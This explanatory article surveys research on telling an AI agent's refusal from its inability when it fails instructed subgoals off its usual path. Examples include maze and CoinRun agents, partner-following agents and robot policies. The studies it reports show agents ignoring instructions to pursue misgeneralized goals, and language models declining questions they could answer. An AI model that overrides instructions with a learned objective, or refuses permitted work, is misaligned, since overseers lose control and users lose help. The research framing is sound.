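# Telling refusal from inability when AI agents fail subgoals off their usual path

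## What is an off-path subgoal, and why does a failure on one have two explanations?

An off-path subgoal is an intermediate state or task that someone tells a trained AI agent to reach, and that is not on the route the agent would otherwise take. Researchers set such subgoals to find out whether instructions can redirect an agent. A failure may be a refusal or an inability, and a table of success rates does not show which. In a refusal, the agent had the skill to reach the subgoal, but a goal or habit left over from training determined what it did. "Refusal" here does not imply a conscious decision. In an inability, the agent lacked the skill to reach the subgoal from the unfamiliar places the instruction sent it into, and would have failed even with nothing competing for its actions.

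Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which a policy maps each state to a probability for each action and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

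A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has an input for an instruction, g, that a plain policy, π(a | s), lacks. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a policy whose actions depend on the state of the environment and the agent's current goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a goal as a triple: the vector g that the policy receives, a reward function that scores states for that goal, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving it. Formally, a subgoal is one more value of g, but a policy that receives g may not use it. If the same action earned the reward in some state whatever g was, training did not push the network to use g in that state.

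### A maze with a side branch

In a small example maze, a corridor runs from the start square to the top-right corner, and a side branch halfway along it leads to a dead end. The designers reward the agent for reaching the corner. Its policy also accepts the coordinates of a target square, and in training those targets lay along the corridor. If someone then sets the target to the last square of the side branch, the agent may walk past the junction to the corner, or it may wander near the junction until time runs out.

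The square in the side branch is the off-path subgoal. The corner is the agent's learned terminal objective, the goal that training has made it pursue by default. A conflict probe is a test that puts the two in conflict and records which one the agent pursues.

The maze is a simplified version of one that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random squares, the agent passed it by and went to the corner. They distinguish the intended objective, which the reward expressed, from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to optimize. A learned terminal objective is a behavioral objective. An observer infers it from what the agent does, and it may differ from anything the designers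 intended.

An agent may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tested an agent from that experiment in about 5,000 mazes and examined "decision squares", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. A few features of each maze were enough to predict which path the agent would take, which suggests that it pursued different goals under different conditions.

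In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, in 276 combinations. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents were still drawn to features rewarded in the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share those features. The goal that competes with a subgoal may therefore come from a stage of training that whoever gives the instruction doesn't know about. Brown and Young also separately counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. A plain success rate would combine these with episodes in which the agent went to the wrong object.

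### Moving the target changes two things

When the target is on the corridor, the instruction and the agent's default agree, and every square on the way is familiar. The agent will do well, but this is no evidence that it used the instruction. When the target is in the side branch, the action that serves it at the junction (turn) conflicts with the action that serves the corner (go straight on). An agent that does turn also enters squares it seldom or never saw in training. Those squares are out of distribution, so what it learned about moving through the corridor may not carry over to them.

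The two changes occur together because of how training works. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that an agent that stops exploring towards the end of training ends up training only on the states along its best routes. They give the example of a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the tip of one of four arms and must reach the centre. The background colour depends on which arm it starts from, so along the best routes the colour predicts the correct move perfectly. A network can therefore learn to choose its move from the colour alone, which works on those routes but fails if the agent is on another arm with the same background.

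*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) isolates this half of the problem in an experiment on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in the same corner, earns a reward of 2 for reaching a fixed terminal square, and loses 0.04 per step. In the test, it starts in a different corner, but the terminal square stays where it was. The agent has no competing goal. Its knowledge is a table with one value for each action in each square, so a failure cannot be due to a neural network misreading the scene.

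Agents using two different exploration strategies learned the training task perfectly. One used the common strategy of taking the best action it knows most of the time and a random one otherwise. It did badly and erratically from the new corner, averaged over 100 runs. The other used a strategy that seeks out actions it has seldom tried, and it reliably found the best route. An agent can therefore fail just because the squares are unfamiliar, even though its goal has not changed.

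The ambiguity can be put in numbers. Suppose the agent in the maze reaches the side-branch square in 20 of 100 trials. Let q be the share of trials in which the instruction governs its route, and r the chance that it arrives when the instruction does. Leaving lucky arrivals aside, the success rate is

success rate = q × r.

If q = 0.2 and r = 1, the agent knows the way to the square perfectly but usually goes to the corner instead. If q = 1 and r = 0.2, it always sets out for the square but usually gets lost. Any other pair whose product is 0.2 fits the observed success rate equally well. A high success rate is less ambiguous, because a rate of 0.95 requires both q and r to be at least 0.95. The model is crude, since a policy need not pick a destination and then walk to it, but it explains why only the failures need further tests.

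Two papers by GyeongTaek Lee contain a real case. In *Learning user-defined sub-goals using memory editing in reinforcement learning* (2022), Lee trained an agent to cross a grid to a fixed target. The training also used edited copies of the agent's past runs, which rewarded it for passing chosen points on the way. The agent reached most of the subgoals that Lee then set, but missed some that required zigzags or long detours. Lee's one-sentence explanation includes both refusal, because the agent's task was to reach the final point, and inability, because it had no training in moving to those subgoals.

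The sequel, *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also leaves both explanations open. Earlier agents could ignore subgoals that got in the way of the final goal, and users could control them only in areas the agents had visited. An agent trained only on forward paths headed left even when the subgoals lay to its right. Lee added reversed copies of the agent's paths to the training data, and the agent then passed through the subgoals in all 20 scenarios of a further test. The reversed paths supplied the missing experience, which could have cured an inability, but they also rewarded moving away from the final target, which weakened the conflict between the subgoals and the final goal. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether inability or that conflict had caused the failures.

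### The partner-following agent

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drew the underlying distinction while studying why agents that do well in training misbehave in new settings, whether or not anyone has given them a subgoal. It used an agent that moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it.

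They then changed the test in two ways. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the agent's skills did not carry over to the new situation. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue a goal nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues had first called this "objective robustness failure" but adopted the term "goal misgeneralization".

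The contrast is so clear because each test disturbs one thing. The flip corrupts only the agent's view, and the anti-expert only makes it wrong to follow the partner. An off-path subgoal disturbs both at once. *DeRail* (2026), a study of switching a robot's instructions mid-task, found the same contrast. Replacing the instruction often left the robot's behaviour orderly, and in one case it grasped an object that belonged to a different task, while interfering with its vision produced erratic motion. These findings come from direct inspection of the robots' runs.

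Under the definition used by Shah and colleagues, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended goal in the new setting. "Capable" provisionally means that the system could learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. The anti-expert runs show that the agent can navigate and imitate, but finding the right order without an honest guide also requires exploring after a penalty, and the runs don't show that it can do this. Similarly, an agent that walks to the corner of the maze has shown that it can walk the corridor, but not that it can take the side branch.

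### Why the answer matters

The remedies differ, and the wrong one can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned components: a model of how the world changes when it acts, and a model of how much reward each state brings. A better world model should reduce capability failures, but it can make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A better map of the side branch would help an agent that gets lost there, but an agent whose reward model favours the corner would use the map to get back to the corner sooner. The argument assumes a planner with separable parts, which many trained networks lack, so it suggests that the problem is possible but doesn't predict how often it will occur.

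In robotics, the practical choice is between collecting more demonstrations and finding a way to call up skills the robot already has. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are often capable of the right motion but fail to produce it when instructed. They kept the network's weights fixed and nudged its movements towards a target position supplied from outside. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 32% to 79%. On a set of hard simulated tasks, one model's success rate rose from 5.3% to 20.6%, so it still failed about four in five attempts.

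Langosco and colleagues observe that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split language models' errors into bias, where the same wrong result occurs on every run, and variance, where results differ between runs. The share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and they would shift research priorities accordingly. Bias and variance do not correspond to refusal and inability, though, because an agent that gets stuck at the same wall on every run shows bias without pursuing any goal.

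"Subgoals cannot control this agent" may mean that the agent has the skill but does not follow instructions, in which case making it more skilful will not help. Or it may mean that the agent could not have done the task anyway, so nobody has yet seen whether it would obey. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating these two meanings. It calls a robot policy steerable at a given moment if the policy can still complete a new task when the instruction changes then. Three leading models succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks when they did each one separately, but their average success after a mid-task switch was between 25% and 40%.

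Chen and colleagues assume that the policies are competent at each task, so they attribute the gap to poor steerability rather than poor skill. But that assumption covers each task only from the states in that task's own demonstrations. As Chen and colleagues stress, the demonstrations never paired one state with two instructions. A robot that can put the bowl in the sink from its usual starting position may therefore be unable to do it when its arm is already at the oven door.

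## What counts as being unable, and what counts as refusing?

An agent with no competing goal can still fail a subgoal if its training never paired its current state with the instruction it is given, as when the robot's arm is at the oven door and the instruction is about the bowl. This is one of several ways an off-path subgoal can be too hard.

### Missing pairs and growing errors

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls the skill the robot needs *combinatorial generalisation*. It means getting from a state to a goal when no single training run contained both, but pieces of different runs would join into a path. In a small example, none of the policies that collected the data ever went from state 2 to state 4. A policy that imitates the pooled data may do so, even though its training never covered that pair of state and goal.

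Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* with an agent that moves around a grid, picking up boxes and putting them down. In training, the boxes start in one quarter of the grid and have to go to an adjacent quarter. In the test, they have to go to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two transfers of the kind the agent has practised. With enough training, the agent will have seen every starting arrangement and every goal arrangement, but never in that combination. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew. Larger networks made much more difference than the choice between the two standard ways of learning from reward.

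Part of the difficulty is that an agent can meet unfamiliar states on the way to its goal. For example, it may drop one box in the goal quarter while others are still in the quarter between, an arrangement that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test "open" if efficient solutions are likely to pass through states outside the training data, and "closed" if every solution can stay inside it. Failure in a closed test points to difficulty in combining known pieces. In an open test, the network may be misreading a scene it has never encountered. A target in the side branch of the maze makes the test open, because the agent seldom or never entered those squares in training.

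Small deviations can lead even a policy that does well on its training task into unfamiliar states. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent robot policies that learn by imitation can often cope when observations are unfamiliar only briefly, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to make errors compound until the policy cannot recover.

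A chain of steps can fail much more often than any single step. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, it completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about once in 400 attempts. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 raises it for the whole chain to about 0.17. They then trained models on single algebraic operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The product probably overestimates success for a robot that is drifting off course, because one bad movement makes the next state less familiar.

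### Subgoals too far away, too close or impossible

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses subgoals and a low-level policy acts to reach them. This is a good setting for studying inability because the low-level policy is typically rewarded for reaching whatever subgoal it receives, so it has no terminal objective of its own to pursue instead.

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) allow the low-level policy at most H actions to reach each subgoal. H is five in their worked example and generally 20 to 30 in two-level agents controlling simulated robots. The high level learns mainly from subgoals that the low level reached within H actions. If the high level then proposes a subgoal farther away, the agent may act erratically, because the low-level policy was not trained on such distances. They distinguish subgoals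 that no policy could reach in H actions from subgoals that the best policy could reach but the current one cannot. Tests with off-path subgoals need the same distinction, because a time limit that is too short causes failures that don't reflect the agent's skill.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much distance matters. An existing two-level agent succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of eight hard maze tasks. When they kept its low-level policy but replaced the high-level one with an oracle that always gave the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path, success rose to around 90%. The low-level policy could walk each stretch of the maze, but the agent failed because it could not choose which stretch to walk next. Single-level agents show a similar pattern. In *Imagining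 Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), a policy trained by imitation generalised moderately well in small mazes but struggled in larger ones as the distances grew.

The two-level agent chose badly because its estimates of progress were wrong. It learned a value V(s, g), which should be higher the closer state s is to goal g. Along the best route, any later state s_j should therefore score higher than an earlier state s_i:

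V(s_j, g) > V(s_i, g) whenever j > i.

Ahn and colleagues compared learned values with true ones along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The two matched close to the goal, but far from it the learned values often fell where they should have risen. The high-level policy learns from the difference in value between the current state and a candidate subgoal, so when that difference has the wrong sign, the policy learns to prefer subgoals that lead away from the goal.

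Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit-Implicit Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks with Sparse Reward*, ran 1,000 tests on each of two tasks, stacking blocks and pushing them, and sorted the failures by distance to the subgoal. Far more failures occurred at distances of 0 to 0.1 and above 1.0 than in between. They suggest that a distant subgoal is still a long task, which the policy has trouble completing. A very close subgoal differs so little from the current state that the policy treats it as already reached. More skill at moving would not fix this second kind of failure, because the policy has failed to recognise the target.

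The near cluster is the more surprising result. The far cluster is weaker evidence than it looks, because distance is measured from the subgoal to where the episode ended. A run that went badly for any reason therefore tends to land in the far group. The figures are also failure counts, not rates. The oracle experiment is better evidence about distance because it changed the subgoals and kept the low-level policy fixed.

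An agent can also be wrong about what is reachable. When Levy and colleagues removed subgoal testing from their method, the high-level policy always learned to propose impossible subgoals. Its value estimates for them were high, probably because no training example had marked them as bad. The full method tests 30% of subgoals with the current low-level policy, without random exploration, and penalises each miss. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the same fault in agents that generate their own targets while planning. Most of them pursue impossible targets as readily as feasible ones. Zhao improved several kinds of planning agent by adding a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets.

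A filter like Zhao's could also make the opposite mistake and reject an off-path subgoal that the agent can reach. This failure would be an inability, because the filter would reject the subgoal even if no other goal competed with it. To an observer, though, the agent would seem to be ignoring its instruction in order to do something else.

The usual measures of reachability don't help with such cases. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) divides the agent's final distance from the subgoal by its initial distance. An agent that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, and lower scores are better. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) uses failed and partly successful attempts to separate unreachable subgoals from admissible ones. Both approaches make sense when the low-level policy has no aim other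 than reaching the subgoal. But if an agent knew the side branch perfectly and always walked to the corner instead, they would still mark the side branch as hard to reach.

Finally, the agent may have the skill but not connect the instruction with it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, report that π0, a vision-language-action model, succeeded 94.2% of the time on a set of simulated tasks under normal conditions and 61.0% when the instructions were changed. Such a drop can occur even when the robot can perform the movements as well as before.

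### Why unfamiliarity does not prove inability

Many of these failures start in unfamiliar states, but unfamiliarity may be an unreliable sign of inability. In a small grid, we can measure unfamiliarity by counting how often the agent has had each goal in each state. The count has to cover these pairs because an agent may have seen a square a thousand times and a goal a thousand times without ever having had that goal in that square. Counting soon becomes impractical in larger environments. Three boxes on a four-by-four board have 560 possible arrangements, eight boxes on a five-by-five board have more than a million, and a robot's camera hardly ever records the same image twice.

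Researchers therefore use substitutes. One is to train several copies of a network on the same data and measure how much their outputs disagree. The copies tend to agree where the data settled the answer and to disagree elsewhere. Another is random network distillation, which *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on the training data. The second network predicts well on observations like those in training and poorly on new ones, so its error is a score for novelty. Both networks take the policy's own encoding of the scene as input, because unusual encodings predict failure better than unusual raw images do.

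But policies often succeed in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that π0 succeeded 79.6% of the time under changed lighting and 78.5% against changed backgrounds, but only 15.8% when the camera was in a different position. When they replaced π0's training objective with their own and kept the same underlying network design, success with the moved camera rose to 61.7%. If the camera positions were equally new to both versions, novelty alone cannot explain the original failures. Results from the larger networks in the box-moving experiments support the same conclusion. The state and the training data determine novelty, but ability also depends on how the network generalises.

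Alarms built on familiar runs make the corresponding mistake. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) used successful runs under familiar conditions to set its thresholds for predicting failure. The thresholds worked well in simulation, even after the camera was bumped. They flagged failure too readily on real robots that started from unfamiliar conditions, probably because successful runs there were less polished than those used to set the thresholds. A high novelty score is a reason to test an agent's competence in that state, but it can't replace the test.

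### What a refusal can consist of

Refusal is clearest when an agent pursues a competing objective, as the maze agent did when it passed the cheese and another agent did when it followed the anti-expert. If someone blocked such an agent's usual route, it would probably look for another.

A habit triggered by the scene is less like a goal. An agent that picks its move from the background colour, as in the cross-shaped grid, would keep making that move even if it no longer led to the centre. Robot policies can learn similar shortcuts, in which the layout of a scene triggers a familiar movement.

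The case for counting a habit as a refusal is practical. If the agent can reach the subgoal when the trigger is absent, then it has the skill and something it learned in training has overridden the instruction, so the remedies for a refusal apply. An outside observer may also struggle to tell a habit from an objective, because both produce the same actions on the usual route.

One argument against calling a habit "refusal" is that the word suggests the agent is pursuing an end. People may then expect the agent to work around obstacles, which a habit gives no reason to expect. A deeper difficulty is that some policies never learned to use the instruction in the scene in question. If the habit were removed, such a policy might still fail because it can't follow the instruction there. That is an inability to use the instruction, even if the agent can make every movement involved.

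It is best to call a failure a refusal only when inability has been ruled out. A habit counts as the cause of a refusal if the agent carries out the same instruction once the habit's trigger is removed and the rest of the task is unchanged. Until someone has shown this, "the agent followed a habit" describes the failure but does not establish its cause.

Language agents can also make a declared refusal, stating that they will not or cannot do the task. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts these statements into "cannot" and "should not". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses finer categories, including refusals that cite a lack of capacity, the model's own rules, or the harm in the request. Its annotators must disregard phrases such as "As an AI", and they treat "I cannot fulfill this request" alone as giving no substantive reason. It counts a refusal as capacity-based if the model claims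 to lack the capability. That claim may be false, and a model may also cite a rule when it could not have done the task anyway.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines a model that declined questions in some areas, such as those about its provider and its policies, although it showed the relevant kind of ability elsewhere. The paper calls this pattern "learned incapacity", a term that doesn't clearly mean either refusal or inability. It considers two rival explanations. One is a simple filter that reacts to certain words, but paraphrases without those words drew similar refusals. The other is that the model lacked the information, which the paper concludes cannot fully explain the pattern. The argument against a filter is stronger, because skill in one area is only indirect evidence of knowledge in another. The model may therefore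 have been unable to answer some of the questions it declined.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of declared refusal, for lack of knowledge and on safety grounds, also share structure inside the network. It found that features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the final layers.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long analysed ability with a conditional: someone can do a thing if they would do it were they to try. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this to machine learning. On its account, a model is able to do a task if it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" under some set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the method of sampling the model's output. The account deliberately requires success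 under only some conditions, because a change of prompt can turn failure into success without changing the model. A maze in which nothing competes with the subgoal would be another such condition.

It is hard to define "trying" for an AI agent. A golfer can intend to hole a putt and miss, so the intention is separate from the result. But a goal-conditioned policy may not have a separate stage where it has adopted a goal and not yet acted on it.

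Harding and Sharadin therefore define trying by what best explains the output, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same when it changes in ways that don't. Suppose a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would give the same answer to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add. Under their protocol, evaluators discard such outputs, right or wrong, and judge the ability on the rest.

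In the maze, moving the target from one dead end to another would be a change that matters, while repainting a wall would not. An agent that walks to the corner wherever the target is has not tried to reach the target, so its failures are not evidence about its ability. An agent that always turns into the correct branch and then gets lost has tried and failed, which is evidence that it is unable. So far the analysis distinguishes refusal from inability correctly.

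The behavioural test works less well for an agent that is lost. If unfamiliar squares make its movements erratic, they may change when someone repaints a wall and bear no relation to the target. The test then counts the agent as not trying, and the protocol discards its runs, even though the agent is clearly unable to reach the target. The protocol also discards the runs of an agent that doesn't understand the instruction, because its route doesn't depend on the target. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of inputs, and they suggest looking at its internal states. They also say that behaviour alone will never fully settle which explanation of an output is best.

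They also acknowledge that the simple conditional analysis has well-known problems. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised one in 1968 with the case of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. This person would take a red sweet if they chose to, but the aversion stops them from choosing to, so it seems wrong to say they can take one. An agent with an overwhelming habit of walking to the corner is in a similar position. It would reach the side branch if the instruction governed its route, but the instruction never governs its route while the corner is open.

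If inability means failure that would remain even if nothing competed with the subgoal, this agent is refusing. This definition is reasonable because it separates skill from control. But under it, an agent can count as able even when nobody can get it to use the skill in the situation where they want it, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know that too.

### A success rate under stated conditions

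In practice, a success rate can mostly replace the idea of "trying" in a definition of ability. An agent is able to reach a subgoal if it succeeds at or above a stated rate, given specified starting states, time limit and help, and with nothing competing for its actions. It is unable if the evidence puts its rate below that threshold. If the evidence doesn't establish whether the rate meets the threshold, the question stays open.

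The threshold for ability is a choice, and published thresholds conflict. Wang, Duan and colleagues call a sequence of subgoals feasible if the probability of getting from each to the next is above zero. That is too weak here, because an agent moving at random would eventually reach most squares. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a language model's capability if its chance of success on one attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a rate below about 0.023 as incapability, a rate of at least 0.125 as capability, and rates in between as transitional. A success rate of 0.015 therefore counts as capability under the second standard but incapability under the third.

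The right threshold depends on the use. The 0.125 figure comes from a budget of eight attempts, in which a model with that success rate would succeed once on average. A household would want a much higher success rate from a robot that carries dishes. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful task, even one success might be cause for concern.

A run of failures never brings the estimated rate down to zero. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 128 attempts is (1 − p)¹²⁸. The largest p that still gives this outcome at least a 5% chance satisfies

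(1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023.

After 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts, gives almost the same limit. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Tests on physical robots are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, and if all 20 failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 14%.

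The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If a policy always picks the same action in the same state and the simulator has no randomness, 128 runs from one starting square amount to a single attempt. The tester then has to vary the starting state, so the result describes a range of states rather than one.

The same average over such a range can come from two different situations. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates them by repeating every task. In its hand-made example, a model at first solves nine tasks out of ten on every attempt. It might then lose capability, so that it solves six tasks every time and the other four never. Or it might lose reliability, so that it still solves the same nine tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four attempts. Likewise, a 20% success rate on side-branch targets could mean that the agent always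 reaches a fifth of the squares, or that it reaches every square a fifth of the time. The agent is unable to reach most of the squares in the first case, while in the second, whether it counts as able depends on the threshold.

Whether an agent counts as able depends as much on the help it is given as on the success threshold. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of language models that also take images, defines three success rates for any task that depends on earlier steps: one with no help on those steps, one with their correct results supplied, and one with false results supplied. The two-level maze agent's success rates with and without the oracle also differed in the help it received. Both rates are correct, but they measure what the agent can do under different conditions. The network's weights are also among those conditions, and tuning changes them, so the provisional test that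 Shah and colleagues use, "could learn it with little tuning", concerns a slightly different agent.

In the maze, the criterion might require the agent to reach the side-branch square from the junction within 50 steps in at least 80% of trials when the corner no longer attracts it. Suppose it does so in 95 of 100 trials, but in only 20 of 100 when the corner attracts it again. In the earlier notation, r is about 0.95, and q, the share of trials in which the instruction governs the route, is about 0.2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21. Most of the failures would be refusals. This estimate assumes that r is the same in both arrangements, which is false if removing the conflict also made the route easier.

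## What can the failed run itself show?

If an agent reaches the side-branch square in 20 of 100 trials, the success rate counts the other 80 only as failures. Recordings of those 80 runs also show where the agent first left the route to the subgoal, how close it got and where it ended up. Checking them requires no further experiments, and it often makes either refusal or inability a much more likely explanation than the other.

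### Where the agent leaves the route

With a map of the maze, an observer can work out the best move towards the subgoal from every square and compare it with the agent's actual move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through text maps of small grids one step at a time. The model chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Errors that increase with difficulty suggest limited skill. If the agent is pursuing a competing goal, its errors should instead occur where the routes to the two goals diverge, and they should lead towards the competing goal.

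Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless object would compete with the goal, by putting a key in a grid that had no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards it. But many random errors would also lead towards the key, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually shorten the distance to any given square. In another grid, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% when the key was absent. With about 100 runs of each kind, a gap that small could be due to chance.

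In the maze, the steps before the junction fit both destinations, so the first informative step is the one at the junction. An agent that goes straight on is behaving as it would if it were drawn to the corner. An agent that turns and then keeps bumping into walls looks unable. It is harder to interpret a run in which the agent turns, goes halfway down the side branch, comes back out and walks to the corner. The agent may have lost its way, or it may have been drawn to the corner after a delay, and the recording would look the same in both cases.

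### How the run ends

Besides their cheese mazes, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random reachable place, and the agent generally went past it to the end of the level.

They counted two kinds of bad outcome. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured the first in the training levels and the second in the test levels, so the two rates come from different sets of runs. A low rate of capability failure shows that the agent can reach the end of a level, but not that it can reach a coin on an awkward ledge halfway along.

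An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin is sometimes in its way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin had some influence on them. Adding a few training levels with a randomly placed coin reduced the misses much further. Tests with off-path subgoals need a similar baseline, since some of the 20 arrivals in the side branch may have had nothing to do with the instruction.

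A run that reaches neither target is easy to misclassify. Brown and Young's model for predicting their maze agents' preferences counted such a run as the choice of a "null object". This is convenient for prediction, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that is lost from one with a preference.

An observer also has to know the agent's usual destination to say that a run ended there. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go to the wall, or just to move right. Its network combined an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An observer relying on those estimates would have concluded that the agent's objective was to reach the wall.

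Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. With no stops in 114 attempts, the true rate of stopping is unlikely to exceed about 2.6% (3 divided by 114). The experiment rules out the wall as the actor's objective, but it shows only that "move right" is the better of two candidates. The difference matters when choosing subgoals, because a subgoal beyond the wall would conflict with the objective of being at the wall but not with moving right.

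An agent that gets stuck can also mislead an observer. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and it trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Occasionally it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the top right corner of the screen. An observer who saw only a map of its movements would think it was stuck for no reason, because the map wouldn't show that it was trying to reach those keys.

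### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a formal way to decide whether a run was goal-directed, by comparing two descriptions of the same moves. A "device" responds to its immediate input by a rule, while an "agent" chooses moves that serve a goal. In the paper's grid, a device's rule depends only on what is in the cell ahead and on its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent has one of four coloured balloons as its goal and usually takes a best move towards it.

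Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal to try, so the test averages over all of them. For an observed run τ, the two averages, called mixtures, are

p_agent(τ) = Σ w(R) p(τ | R) and p_device(τ) = Σ w(d) p(τ | d),

where R ranges over goals, d ranges over rules, and w is the weight each one has before the run. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, then

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

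The maze gives a small example. Suppose an agent already moving right takes ten more steps along a straight corridor and passes the junction after the fifth. The candidate goals are the corner and the side-branch square, with equal weight. If every square has one best move, and we average over all possible error rates, a run of T steps with k best moves has probability

p(τ | R) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

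where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. All ten steps are best moves for the corner, which gives 1/11. Only the first five are best for the side-branch square, which gives a probability 61,236 times smaller. The agent mixture is therefore about 0.045. The device mixture is about 0.0035, because the agent was in the same situation at every step and always responded in the same way. The probability that the run came from an agent is about 0.93.

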